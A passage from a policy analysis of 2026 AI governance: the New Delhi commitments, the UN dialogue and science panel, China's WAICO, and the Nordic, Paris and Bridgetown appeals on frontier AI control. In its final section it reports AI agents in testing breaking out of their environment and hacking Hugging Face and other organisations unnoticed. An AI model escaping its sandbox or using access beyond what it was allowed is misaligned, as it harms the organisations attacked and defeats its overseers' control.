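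Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its refusal to sign in Paris. It had faulted the Paris statement on global governance and national security, and the New Delhi declaration is weaker on both, so those objections alone should have led it to refuse again. Its signature makes it more likely that Britain had also wanted to align with the United States in Paris, though by 2026 it may have expected less of the summits.

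### The Frontier AI Impact Commitments

On 19 February Vaishnaw announced a second set of promises, made by companies and called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Singh and colleagues count thirteen signatories. The Asia Group names eleven, none of them Chinese: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from North America, and BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket from India.

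In the first commitment, the companies promised to publish statistics on how people use their systems, based on anonymised, combined data. Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*, reported that they could publish these themselves or through international collaborations. According to the Asia Group, they are to do so by the next AI summit, due in Geneva in 2027, and should report progress through existing channels such as the G7's Hiroshima process, in which companies describe how they manage AI risks.

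Anthropic and OpenAI had both published studies of this type in 2025, and governments could make good use of such figures. If the data showed that Indian firms were using chatbots mostly to answer customers' complaints, the labour ministry would have early warning of call-centre job losses, which are among the harms that worry poorer countries most. But the companies choose what to count and how to group it.

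According to the Indian ministry's description, quoted by Global Government Forum, the second commitment is for organisations and governments to work together on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for testing AI in under-represented languages and cultures. Companies keep "flexibility" in their choice of tools and methods.

That flexibility matters because a test can be in the right language and still omit what matters to local users. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot gives sound advice on tuberculosis in Hindi could cheaply translate an English medical test. But tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in the West, so the translated test may leave out the questions Indian patients would ask and the local stigma around an illness, according to Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, describes a better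 method, which Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project used to build a set of tests called Samiksha. Community health workers told the designers which terms people use and how long an answer they want.

Either method would satisfy the commitment. Bhatia and her co-authors, who work for civil society groups and a university law programme, welcomed it as a massive step forward after years of lobbying, but they want outsiders to run the tests and companies to publish the results. They note that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one existing benchmark, so the companies have a lot to build.

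The AI Now Institute complained that these were promises the industry could approve. That is hard to dispute for the usage data commitment but a little unfair to the language commitment. Companies would have to spend money to carry out the language commitment well, though nothing obliges them to do so.

Fortune headed its account of the New Delhi pledges "A pair of safety commitments", which is misleading because a company could meet both in full and still release a model that helped someone make a nerve agent. The companies' 2024 Seoul pledges were about safety and included thresholds for intolerable risk. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, describes them as three outcomes on frontier safety that companies should achieve.

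All seven North American companies named by The Asia Group had also signed at Seoul, and the new pledges did not cancel that earlier promise, so on paper they were still bound by it. The four Indian companies had not signed at Seoul. New Delhi was the obvious occasion for India to ask them for a safety framework, but India asked for usage data and language tests instead. Their models are well behind the frontier, so the omission does little harm for now.

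Multilingual evaluations could still help with frontier safety if they included dangerous requests, because they would catch gaps such as GPT-4's weaker safeguards in Zulu. But the ministry describes the tests in terms of whether systems work well for diverse populations, which suggests that most will measure answer quality.

### Where safety and the UN fitted in

Safety featured more in the summit's sessions than in its declaration. Brookings describes sessions on evaluation and transparency, and reports that Yoshua Bengio presented the *International AI Safety Report 2026* in New Delhi. Fifteen research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere launched a Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which The Asia Group says will work on safety research and capacity-building for developing countries. India, which has its own safety institute, did not exclude the subject.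 Brookings concludes that safety persists as a practical problem of testing and standards, while the diffusion of AI, its spread into everyday use, has become the organising idea.

Ashley Casovan, who heads the AI Governance Center at IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance specialists, left the summit more encouraged than she had expected. In *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, Casovan (2026) wrote that she had heard much more emphasis on global cooperation and shared tools, so much that it almost seemed like a return to the discussions at Bletchley. But she was describing cooperation in general, and her examples, which are about languages, adoption and partnership, do not show that governments had gone back to discussing catastrophic risk.

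The Global South led this summit in the sense that India chose the themes and organised the working groups, and 91 governments and organisations accepted the result. No developing country had achieved this in the series before. Carnegie India's scholars think the new direction will be difficult to reverse when the summit moves to Geneva. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, was more cautious. Its *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) credited countries of Africa, Latin America and Asia with shaping the tone of the discussion, "if not yet the substance". Research ICT Africa distinguishes between strategic and symbolic participation. India's part was clearly strategic, but for most of the other 42 Global South endorsers, the public record shows only that they endorsed a text finished before the summit opened, which is closer to symbolic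 participation.

DFRLab's sharpest criticism was that the New Delhi declaration refers to "existing international and other initiatives" without naming the UN's scientific panel or its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was due to open five months later. DFRLab saw this as a sign that parallel efforts were developing in isolation. It also found no enforceable safety standards and no mechanisms to address bias, surveillance or job losses, although it conceded that the earlier summits had not been designed to produce binding rules either.

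Leaving out the UN bodies made it easier for the United States to sign, whether or not India intended that. It was also a loss for developing countries, because the General Assembly is where they have the most votes and where the Group of 77 had fought for the dialogue. President Lula argued for the UN at the summit, but Brazil still endorsed the declaration.

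## The UN dialogue in Geneva and China's new AI organisation, July 2026

The New Delhi declaration did not mention the UN's two new AI bodies, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel. Within five months, on 6 and 7 July 2026, governments met in Geneva for the first Dialogue, where the panel presented its first report and warned that safeguards were falling behind AI's capabilities. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. In both cities, developing countries mostly asked for skills, computing power and access.

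### Who came to Geneva

Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired the dialogue. The United Nations (2026) had described it as a place to discuss cooperation and share good practice, so delegates were not negotiating a treaty. After the panel's presentation, they discussed four themes: AI's opportunities and effects; the AI divide; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights and human oversight. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the first two themes in the same two-hour slot, so a one-person delegation could attend only one of them.

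The co-chairs counted more than 60 ministers, over 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The EU's diplomatic service reported more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*. Even the lower country count is almost twice the number of countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

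Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in a debate on AI. The attendance totals do not identify newcomers, and his figure is hard to reconcile with earlier events. Eighty-nine countries had endorsed the New Delhi declaration, leaving at most 104 UN members that had not, and many of those had signed the Kigali text or sponsored a UN resolution on AI. He may have been thinking of his advisory body's 2024 finding that 118 countries were party to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. If so, the 111 were new to those initiatives but not to debating AI. His broader point still holds, because most UN members had been outside the main initiatives and most of them took part in Geneva.

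### The scientific panel's first report

The UN chose the 40 members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries, according to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. The members come from all five of the UN's regional groups. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. The panel's membership list (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) includes scientists from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, South Africa, Uganda, India, Iran, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates. The member listed under Iran, Hoda Heidari, teaches at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States.

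In its preliminary report, released on 1 July, the panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities (United Nations, 2026). Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) summarise the evidence behind the warning in a Brookings commentary, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The software tasks that AI agents can handle are doubling in size roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. At that rate, the tasks become three to eight times larger in a year.

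The panel also said that governments need evidence before they act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. This is a problem for ministries that want proof of frontier risk before they deal with it. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's work.

Bengio was blunter in an interview that UN News published before the dialogue and Global Issues reproduced as *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). He said that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users", which covers both loss of control and misuse. He did not forecast such harm, so eWeek's headline makes his claim sound more definite than it was. In the same interview, Ressa said she feared a different catastrophe, an "information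 Armageddon" in which people could no longer tell fact from fiction and democracy would fail.

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and the panel's member from India, Balaraman Ravindran, contributed to the 2026 edition. The two projects differ mainly in who asked for them. The states at the Bletchley summit mandated the safety report, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser to the 2026 edition. The General Assembly created the UN panel and approved its members. A delegate from Burkina Faso could dismiss the safety report as the work of countries Britain invited, but would find it harder to dismiss the UN panel, which includes a scientist from Burkina Faso.

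The panel's broader mandate covers seven areas, including economics, human rights, culture and child safety, so frontier risk has to share space with other subjects. Before its fuller report in 2027, the panel planned briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work. In September it issued a brief on loss of control.

### What governments asked for

The co-chairs consulted for six months before the meeting and received over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The ranking covers all governments, so it does not separate the priorities of Global South governments from those of others. But it is consistent with the position of the Group of 77, which had called capacity-building its core priority when the Assembly set up the dialogue.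 The ranking does not show that governments dismissed safety, only that they placed it below capacity-building.

In the UN News interview, Tammsaar said developing countries feared that AI was moving so fast that they might never catch up. López pointed out that some countries still struggle with basic connectivity. CADE reported calls in Geneva for investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions, and for the capacity to develop and govern AI as well as use it. The Pakistani and Costa Rican speakers also objected to a few countries and companies controlling AI.

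Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, came closest to the frontier-safety agenda. She led the safety theme with Rebecca Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large technology companies. In September they set out what they wanted in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026):

- Independent testers should check new AI systems against agreed capability thresholds before release.
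- Developers should publish their safety protocols, and there should be clear monitoring and reporting of incidents after deployment.
- The panel's findings should feed formally into the dialogue's negotiations.
- The UN should build a common safety baseline from existing texts, including the promises companies made at Seoul.
- A trust fund, like the one that supports the UN's climate panel, should pay for poorer countries to take part.

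The first demand revives the Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds. Costa Rica had not been at Bletchley or Seoul, so a government outside the original group is asking for one of that group's most specific ideas. Costa Rica also has its own reason to worry, after the 2022 ransomware attack on its public agencies. But the article appeared after several technology executives had called for slower AI development, so it is better evidence of the minister's views in September than of what governments agreed in July.

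African leaders also gained more direct access to the companies that week. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, had helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission on 2 July. Its members include leaders from Namibia, Nigeria, Rwanda and Togo, as well as executives from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Rwanda and Nigeria had both signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts on frontier risk, but the commission's priority is internet access for the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

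### The co-chairs' summary and the civil society statement

The dialogue ended without a negotiated declaration. López and Tammsaar wrote a summary in their own names, in which they identified four areas of emerging convergence. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces them:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
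- Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout an AI system's life.
- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to cooperate.

None of the four areas mentions catastrophic harm, weapons or loss of control. Three correspond fairly closely to the meeting's benefits, divide and human rights themes, but the theme of safe, secure and trustworthy AI has no area of its own. This suggests the co-chairs heard less agreement on safety than on access, although the panel had just presented its warning in the same hall. The summary is weak evidence of any one government's position, because no state had to sign it or vote on it.

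Some participants in a Brookings discussion later that month thought that the panel's report had taken the UN beyond capacity-building into safety and security, and that the Geneva meeting was the first real opportunity for Global South governments to shape AI governance. Others found the talk abstract. The General Assembly has given the panel a three-year term but has mandated only one more meeting of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

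Two civil society networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, issued their demands three days before the meeting opened. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) lists five: end AI "extractivism", apply common but differentiated responsibilities, tackle corporate impunity, design data rules for global equity, and invest in public computing power. Extractivism here means taking labour, minerals, land, energy and water from the South to build AI that others own. Under common but differentiated responsibilities, a principle from environmental diplomacy, all states share a duty but those that contributed most to the problem carry more of it.

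The networks and the governments agree on computing power, but the networks are much more critical of companies. They argue that the emerging AI order lacks legitimacy and that AI summits have failed to tackle its core problems. The co-chairs' four areas include companies only as partners in governing AI. A minister who wants a foreign firm to build a data centre has good reason to prefer the co-chairs' approach.

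The networks' demands do not mention engineered viruses or machines escaping control, but they are compatible with strict rules on frontier developers. Before the meeting, Bot Populi, which also wants differentiated responsibilities, called for a precautionary approach to AI. It complained that governments had dropped the idea, discussed at Bletchley, that developers should prove models safe before release. These critics object to safety promises that companies write for themselves, and would accept binding commitments more readily than many governments would.

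### WAICO's members

WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai, outside the UN system. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented it as China's response to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. Reuters counted ten African and twelve Asian states among the founders in *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026). By 12 August WAICO had 38 members, according to *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The intellectual majority"), an analysis of the agreement by Anna Sytnik, a member of the BRICS–Russia expert council.

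The table shows the Global South states whose position is known. It draws on China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the Reuters report, Caixin Global (2026), RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) and Sytnik's article.

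| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Signed on 16 July | Brazil, Cameroon, Cuba, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Venezuela |
| Signed on 30 or 31 July | Brunei, Dominica, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Vietnam |
| Signed, date unclear | South Africa |
| Chose observer status | Bangladesh |
| Considering an invitation in September | Singapore |
| Outside in September | Egypt, India, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |

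None of these accounts names Kenya or Nigeria, but they do not name all ten African founders, so either country may have joined. Of the eleven Global South states (counting Singapore) that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, only Brazil and Indonesia are confirmed members.

India's absence from WAICO is the most significant. India has a border dispute with China, had just hosted its own AI summit, and, like China, wants to speak for the Global South. It also chaired BRICS in 2026. Seven of the eleven BRICS members had signed the WAICO agreement, but the leaders' declaration of 12 September welcomed China's AI conference without mentioning the organisation.

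Washington was also pressing governments to choose between American and Chinese AI initiatives. In June, 35 countries signed an American statement on AI opportunity. The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reported a draft State Department letter warning the signatories against "duplicative initiatives". The draft named neither China nor WAICO, and officials had not sent it as of August. Kazakhstan will test whether a country can avoid choosing, since it joined the American-led Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July.

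### What China offers and how WAICO treats safety

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the day after the signing, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. Caixin Global reports that he also offered AI cooperation centres with groups including ASEAN and the African Union, and a weather-warning system called Mazu for 30 countries. These are China's own pledges, and countries may not need to join WAICO to benefit. The training offer is modest, at fewer than eight places per country each year if shared equally among the Group of 77's members.

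At the conference, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, raised misuse, saying AI should help fight online scams and human trafficking, not enable them.

Under the agreement, WAICO is to promote the development of AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The RCC, a communications body for former Soviet states, says one of WAICO's aims is to promote safe, ethical and trustworthy AI, and lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. "Safe" here has the same broad meaning as in the American UN resolution of 2024. The published descriptions do not mention dangerous capabilities, thresholds or tests of frontier models. China has its own frontier developers and is unlikely to want a new organisation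 inspecting them.

According to Sytnik, the agreement gives members some protection from Chinese control. Each state has one vote on the council, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. But the secretariat is in Shanghai, and the agreement doesn't limit how much one donor can give. WAICO has no permanent scientific body of its own, even though it intends to help align technical standards. It covers only civilian AI.

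In November, Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reported that Iran had proposed a department for AI ethics at the organisation's first summit, in Beijing, and called for fair and affordable access to computing power and models. Iran also raised the military use of AI, which the agreement excludes. Many members had not completed ratification in September, and Russia's government decree accepting the agreement took effect only on 26 November, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*.

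### What a state without its own models gets

| | UN dialogue and panel | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Say in decisions | A seat in the dialogue and a vote in the General Assembly | One vote on the council |
| Evidence about risk | Regular reports by 40 scientists | No permanent scientific body |
| Skills and technology | A capacity-building network of more than 20 countries, and a fund that the UN has yet to propose | Joint projects and shared standards, with separate Chinese pledges of training |
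| Testing of frontier models | None | None announced |
| Main weakness | Little money, and only one more dialogue scheduled | Heavy reliance on China |

Togo shows why a government might want both. Its digital minister, Cina Lawson, warned in 2025 about African societies being left out of AI, and later represented Togo when it joined WAICO. Her ministry can read the UN panel's findings without joining anything, but China has the more concrete offer if it wants engineers trained or a weather-warning system installed.

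Neither body would help Togo find out whether someone could use a Chinese or American model to attack its port. The UN's scientists can describe the danger in general, but they cannot make companies give them access to their models. WAICO might agree on standards for such a test, but China, its most powerful member, is home to some of the companies that would be tested. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay's proposal for independent testing before release would help if the testers shared their results with countries that have no laboratory of their own.

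## The calls to control frontier AI, September to November 2026

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Nobody noticed until Hugging Face raised the alarm days later, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, an opinion article. Anthropic and Meta revealed that their models had also hacked other organisations during tests, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI.

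Until the incidents, governments had discussed agents acting outside their developers' limits mostly as a forecast. The incidents showed that this can happen, but not that people would be unable to stop such agents. In an interview with Goldberg, *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the incidents were the reason for holding a special summit on AI safety in Barbados. The summit produced the last of three non-binding appeals in nine weeks.

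| | Call for Control | Paris Call | Bridgetown Call to Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | 21 September | 9 November | 23 November |
| Sponsors | Finland and Norway | France | Barbados and the UN Secretary-General |
| Backers | 20 states and the European Commission at launch; 32 states by 20 November | Six states at first, 17 by 20 November, and AI companies | The hosts; formal support from other states is unclear |
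| Global South states known to have signed | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, United Arab Emirates | Bahrain | None beyond the host |
| Risk | Testing before release; perhaps a new international institution | Evaluations covering weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Human control of frontier AI and stronger institutions to manage risk |
| Access | Oversight "without widening the gap" between countries | AI "widely available to all" | More investment in AI capacity; shared computing power |

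### What the Call for Control demands

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched their appeal during the UN General Assembly in New York. The text, about 250 words long, is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It mentions AI systems that recently got round testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission. It then makes three demands, each of a different group:

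1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
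3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The first demand has a gap, because a company can promise to test its own models but only governments can make testing mandatory for its rivals. The United States and China, the two countries with the most frontier developers, did not sign.

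The third demand revives the plan for thresholds that ministers made at Seoul in 2024 and then dropped. If evaluators found that a new model could shut down a power grid without human help, the institution would summon its members, and Kenya would hear the finding at the same time as Germany. But the signatories only asked UN members to "explore" such a body. Hindustan Times (2026) noted that the appeal neither sets thresholds nor creates an agency, and that governments would still have to negotiate both.

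The earlier summit texts dealt mainly with access to AI itself. For countries without frontier developers, the second demand adds access to the means of testing it.

The best-known concession to developing countries comes before the demands. The signatories say that tighter oversight must come "without widening the gap between countries" in who benefits from AI. A Kenyan negotiator could cite this against a licensing scheme that only rich firms could afford, or against a cap on chip sales like the one Washington planned in 2025. But it does not oblige anyone to narrow the existing gap.

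The warning is milder than the title suggests. The signatories wrote of "serious risks to safety and security", while the Bletchley Declaration had warned of catastrophic harm. They also did not ask for a slowdown, so a president could sign without accepting Coxon's forecast or Amodei's proposal.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, thought the appeal was too timid. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that politicians were losing control of the companies, not the technology. He argued that a worldwide agreement would take years, while the European Union and the United States could already enforce existing laws and threaten executives with prison. This argument is strong for the European Union but offers less to Kenya, which has no frontier company within reach of its courts and would have to rely on other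 governments to enforce their laws well.

### Who signed and who did not

The launch list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Eleven of the countries are European. Six are in the Global South, as counted in the tables of summit endorsers, and Türkiye is a seventh on some definitions. The presidents of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan and the prime minister of Singapore signed, while foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and Türkiye. No Latin American or Caribbean leader is on the list.

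Kenya, Singapore and the Emirates had signed the main text of every AI summit since Bletchley, so their names on the September 2026 text are no surprise. South Africa's is more informative, because the country had attended neither Bletchley nor Seoul, and the three texts it endorsed in 2025 all gave access more weight than catastrophic risk. The September text, which President Cyril Ramaphosa signed, is mainly about dangerous models.

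India, Brazil, Nigeria and Indonesia did not sign the Finnish text. The absence of India and Indonesia is more noticeable than Brazil's, because both had signed the main text of all four summits, whereas Brazil had not signed the Seoul statement. The text does not explain any country's absence, and the press paid more attention to the great powers. Hindustan Times, an Indian newspaper, reported that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed, but did not mention that India had not.

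The simplest explanation for the absences is that two Nordic governments gathered signatures quickly and did not reach everyone. Britain and France, which worry publicly about frontier AI, were missing too. India also has a plausible policy reason. In February it had hosted a summit whose declaration did not contain the word "risk", and had agreed with Washington to put growth ahead of restriction. Loyalty to Beijing does not explain the absences, because South Africa and Kazakhstan had both signed the agreement to create WAICO, China's new AI organisation, and still joined the appeal. A preference for the UN does not explain Brazil's absence either, since the appeal calls for UN members to build on existing mechanisms.

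By 20 November, the list had grown to 32 states and the Commission, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), which republished a UN News report. The report does not name the twelve new signatories, so any of the four missing governments could be among them.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave his reasons in a Facebook post the day after the launch. He wrote that he wanted AI to benefit Singaporeans, but that a more powerful technology needed stronger protection and the risks crossed borders. He added that governments should look for practical ways to involve more countries. Singapore already has an AI safety institute, so few of the Call's demands on governments would be new to it.

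### The September debates at the UN

Amodei and Altman both spoke at a Security Council session on AI that month and urged governments to work together. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, emphasized instead that developing countries must not become "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", or recipients of standards they had too little part in shaping. She wanted to avoid repeating the economic imbalances of earlier decades. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes no remark by her on weapons or on machines escaping control. She objected to who makes the rules, and could have made the same objection about trade or climate.

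Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, named four dangers of badly governed AI: deeper inequality, exposed critical systems, lost jobs, and dependence on technologies and rules "designed elsewhere". Attacks on critical systems are part of the frontier-safety agenda. The other three are development concerns, and he did not present them as competing with security. He also said good governance could widen access to knowledge and improve public services.

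Many more delegations were raising AI at the UN than in earlier years. Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister, chaired the General Debate, the annual series of speeches by leaders and ministers. He said at its close that 128 delegations had raised AI, up from five four years earlier. Gill's figure was 135, up from almost 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. The two officials were probably counting different things, since Rahman was referring to the General Debate and UN News linked Gill's figure to the whole week of high-level meetings.

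On either count, about two thirds of the UN's members talked about AI, but the counts are little help in working out what they thought. UN News wrote that the 135 leaders had brought up "concerns", but Gill told Goldberg only that 135 countries had mentioned AI, "including its risks". According to Rahman, many speakers had asked who designs AI, who benefits, who bears the risks and who answers for harm. Only the last two questions are about safety, and a minister who asked them could have been thinking of a biased welfare system rather than a catastrophe.

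Reuters quoted no one from Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya or Nigeria. Given the totals, most of the five probably raised AI, but President William Ruto's signature is better evidence of Kenya's position than a mention of AI would be.

President Donald Trump has called AI risk a "hoax", and he told the Assembly that the people who had exaggerated global warming were now claiming that AI would kill everyone. The United States had signed the warning at Bletchley in 2023 along with every other country there. A poorer government that signed a similar warning in September 2026 was contradicting the American president in the same week as his speech, so signing carried slightly more diplomatic risk than it had at Bletchley. The added risk was probably small, since the United States kept sending officials to meetings on the subject.

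UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal on the day of its launch and repeated its idea of an institution that could verify compliance. On 16 September he had listed "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, alongside climate change and deepening inequality, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

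The UN's scientific panel released its first thematic brief that same day, on loss of control, a topic it had not originally planned to cover in its briefs. Governments that distrust the summits will find the topic harder to dismiss when it comes from a panel appointed by the General Assembly. Guterres asked outside experts, including those at frontier companies and safety institutes, to engage with the panel. It needs them because it has no models of its own to test.

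### The Paris Call

France launched a separate appeal seven weeks after the Nordic one. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty leaders, company heads and researchers, mostly by video, and the meeting ended with the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). He had hosted the Paris summit 21 months earlier, and the most specific danger its statement named was damage to information integrity.

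The new text is much more specific. *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, reports that governments, developers and researchers promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with special attention to cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They would also improve early warning of serious incidents and study a dedicated mechanism for cooperation.

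Developers promised to disclose their models' known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, strengthen internal oversight and build in ways to shut the models down. Governments promised to provide secure channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

The public repository would probably help poorer countries most. A regulator in Freetown cannot pay to test whether a model helps people make nerve agents, but could read the results of someone else's test. The repository's usefulness would depend on what developers and governments withheld as sensitive, and they are most likely to withhold the most alarming findings.

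Few Global South states took part at first. Bahrain and Sierra Leone were the only ones among the eight visiting governments whose leaders joined the talks. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) lists the first state signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Sierra Leone, Japan and Britain are not on that list, though their leaders also took part. Bahrain is a small, rich Gulf state that had also signed the Nordic appeal. Sierra Leone is one of the world's poorest countries, so its signature would have been better evidence that the idea appeals beyond countries with money to spend on AI.

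UN News counted 17 states and ten developers behind the Paris Call on 20 November. Three days later, Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), another republished UN News report. The 18th leader may not represent an additional country, since one country can have two signatories, as Finland did on the Nordic text. Neither total comes with a list of names, so the eleven or so states that joined after the first day could include several from Africa or Asia.

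The companies that signed include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The criticism is fair so far, because the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or sanctions (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026). Macron later argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles, which would be a sanction of sorts. Companies could ignore this condition if only small states imposed it. If the European Union did, developers would have to comply or lose a very large market, and users in Sierra Leone would get some of the protection without their government having to enforce anything.

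### Bridgetown and who chose the subject

Barbados was not at the Bletchley or Seoul summits, and in 2024 it sponsored China's UN resolution on AI capacity-building but not the American one on safe AI. On 23 November it co-hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety with the UN in Bridgetown. Gill told Goldberg that Barbados had consistently argued that the countries most exposed to global problems should help shape the solutions. Prime Minister Mia Mottley had made that case about climate change for years.

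Public debate in the Caribbean was already under way in September, when the Jamaica Gleaner editorial *Regulating AI* (2026) said that renewed fears of an apocalyptic future again showed that Jamaica needed a full debate on guard rails.

The UN planned the meeting as a discussion with no negotiated outcome. It expected ministers from Finland and Norway, company representatives, heads of safety institutes, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. The first roundtable covered managing risk, and the second covered access, inclusion and languages. Military AI was not on the agenda, though Guterres used the occasion to repeat his call for a ban on autonomous weapons.

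Gill also said that the risks from the frontier models of a few American and Chinese laboratories are important, but that risks arise wherever people deploy AI without safeguards, accountability or an understanding of local conditions. African researchers had made the same point in criticising safety institutes that test models but ignore how governments and firms use them. The organisers in Bridgetown accepted this point from the start and also kept frontier risk on the agenda.

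### Mottley's demands on liability and switching off

In a public conversation with Guterres, Mottley agreed that a frontier laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the laboratory's models in an emergency. She wanted the kill switch to be "a condition of the sale". She thought it was already late to act ("the horse has already bolted") and that power would stay concentrated unless governments were prepared to legislate.

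A Barbadian bank demanding payment would first have to prove which company's model the agent ran on. It would also need a court with power over that company, and the company would argue that the criminals, or the bank's own weak security, caused the loss. The Paris signatories' promise to clarify responsibility across borders could shorten this process, but it covers only large-scale damage, and a robbery that ruined one Barbadian bank might not count as large in Paris or Washington.

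Mottley's switch also differs from the one in the Paris Call, under which the developer promises to be able to shut a model down. Mottley wants the buyer to have the right to stop using it, or to stop its use in her country, whatever the developer thinks. If software in the tax office began sending out citizens' records, for example, her officials could cut it off immediately, without waiting for the developer to agree that something was wrong.

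Like Indonesia's block on the Grok chatbot in January, the switch could not reach an open-weight model or an attacker abroad. Using it could also cause damage once hospitals or the port depended on the system, so the government would have to keep a way of working without AI.

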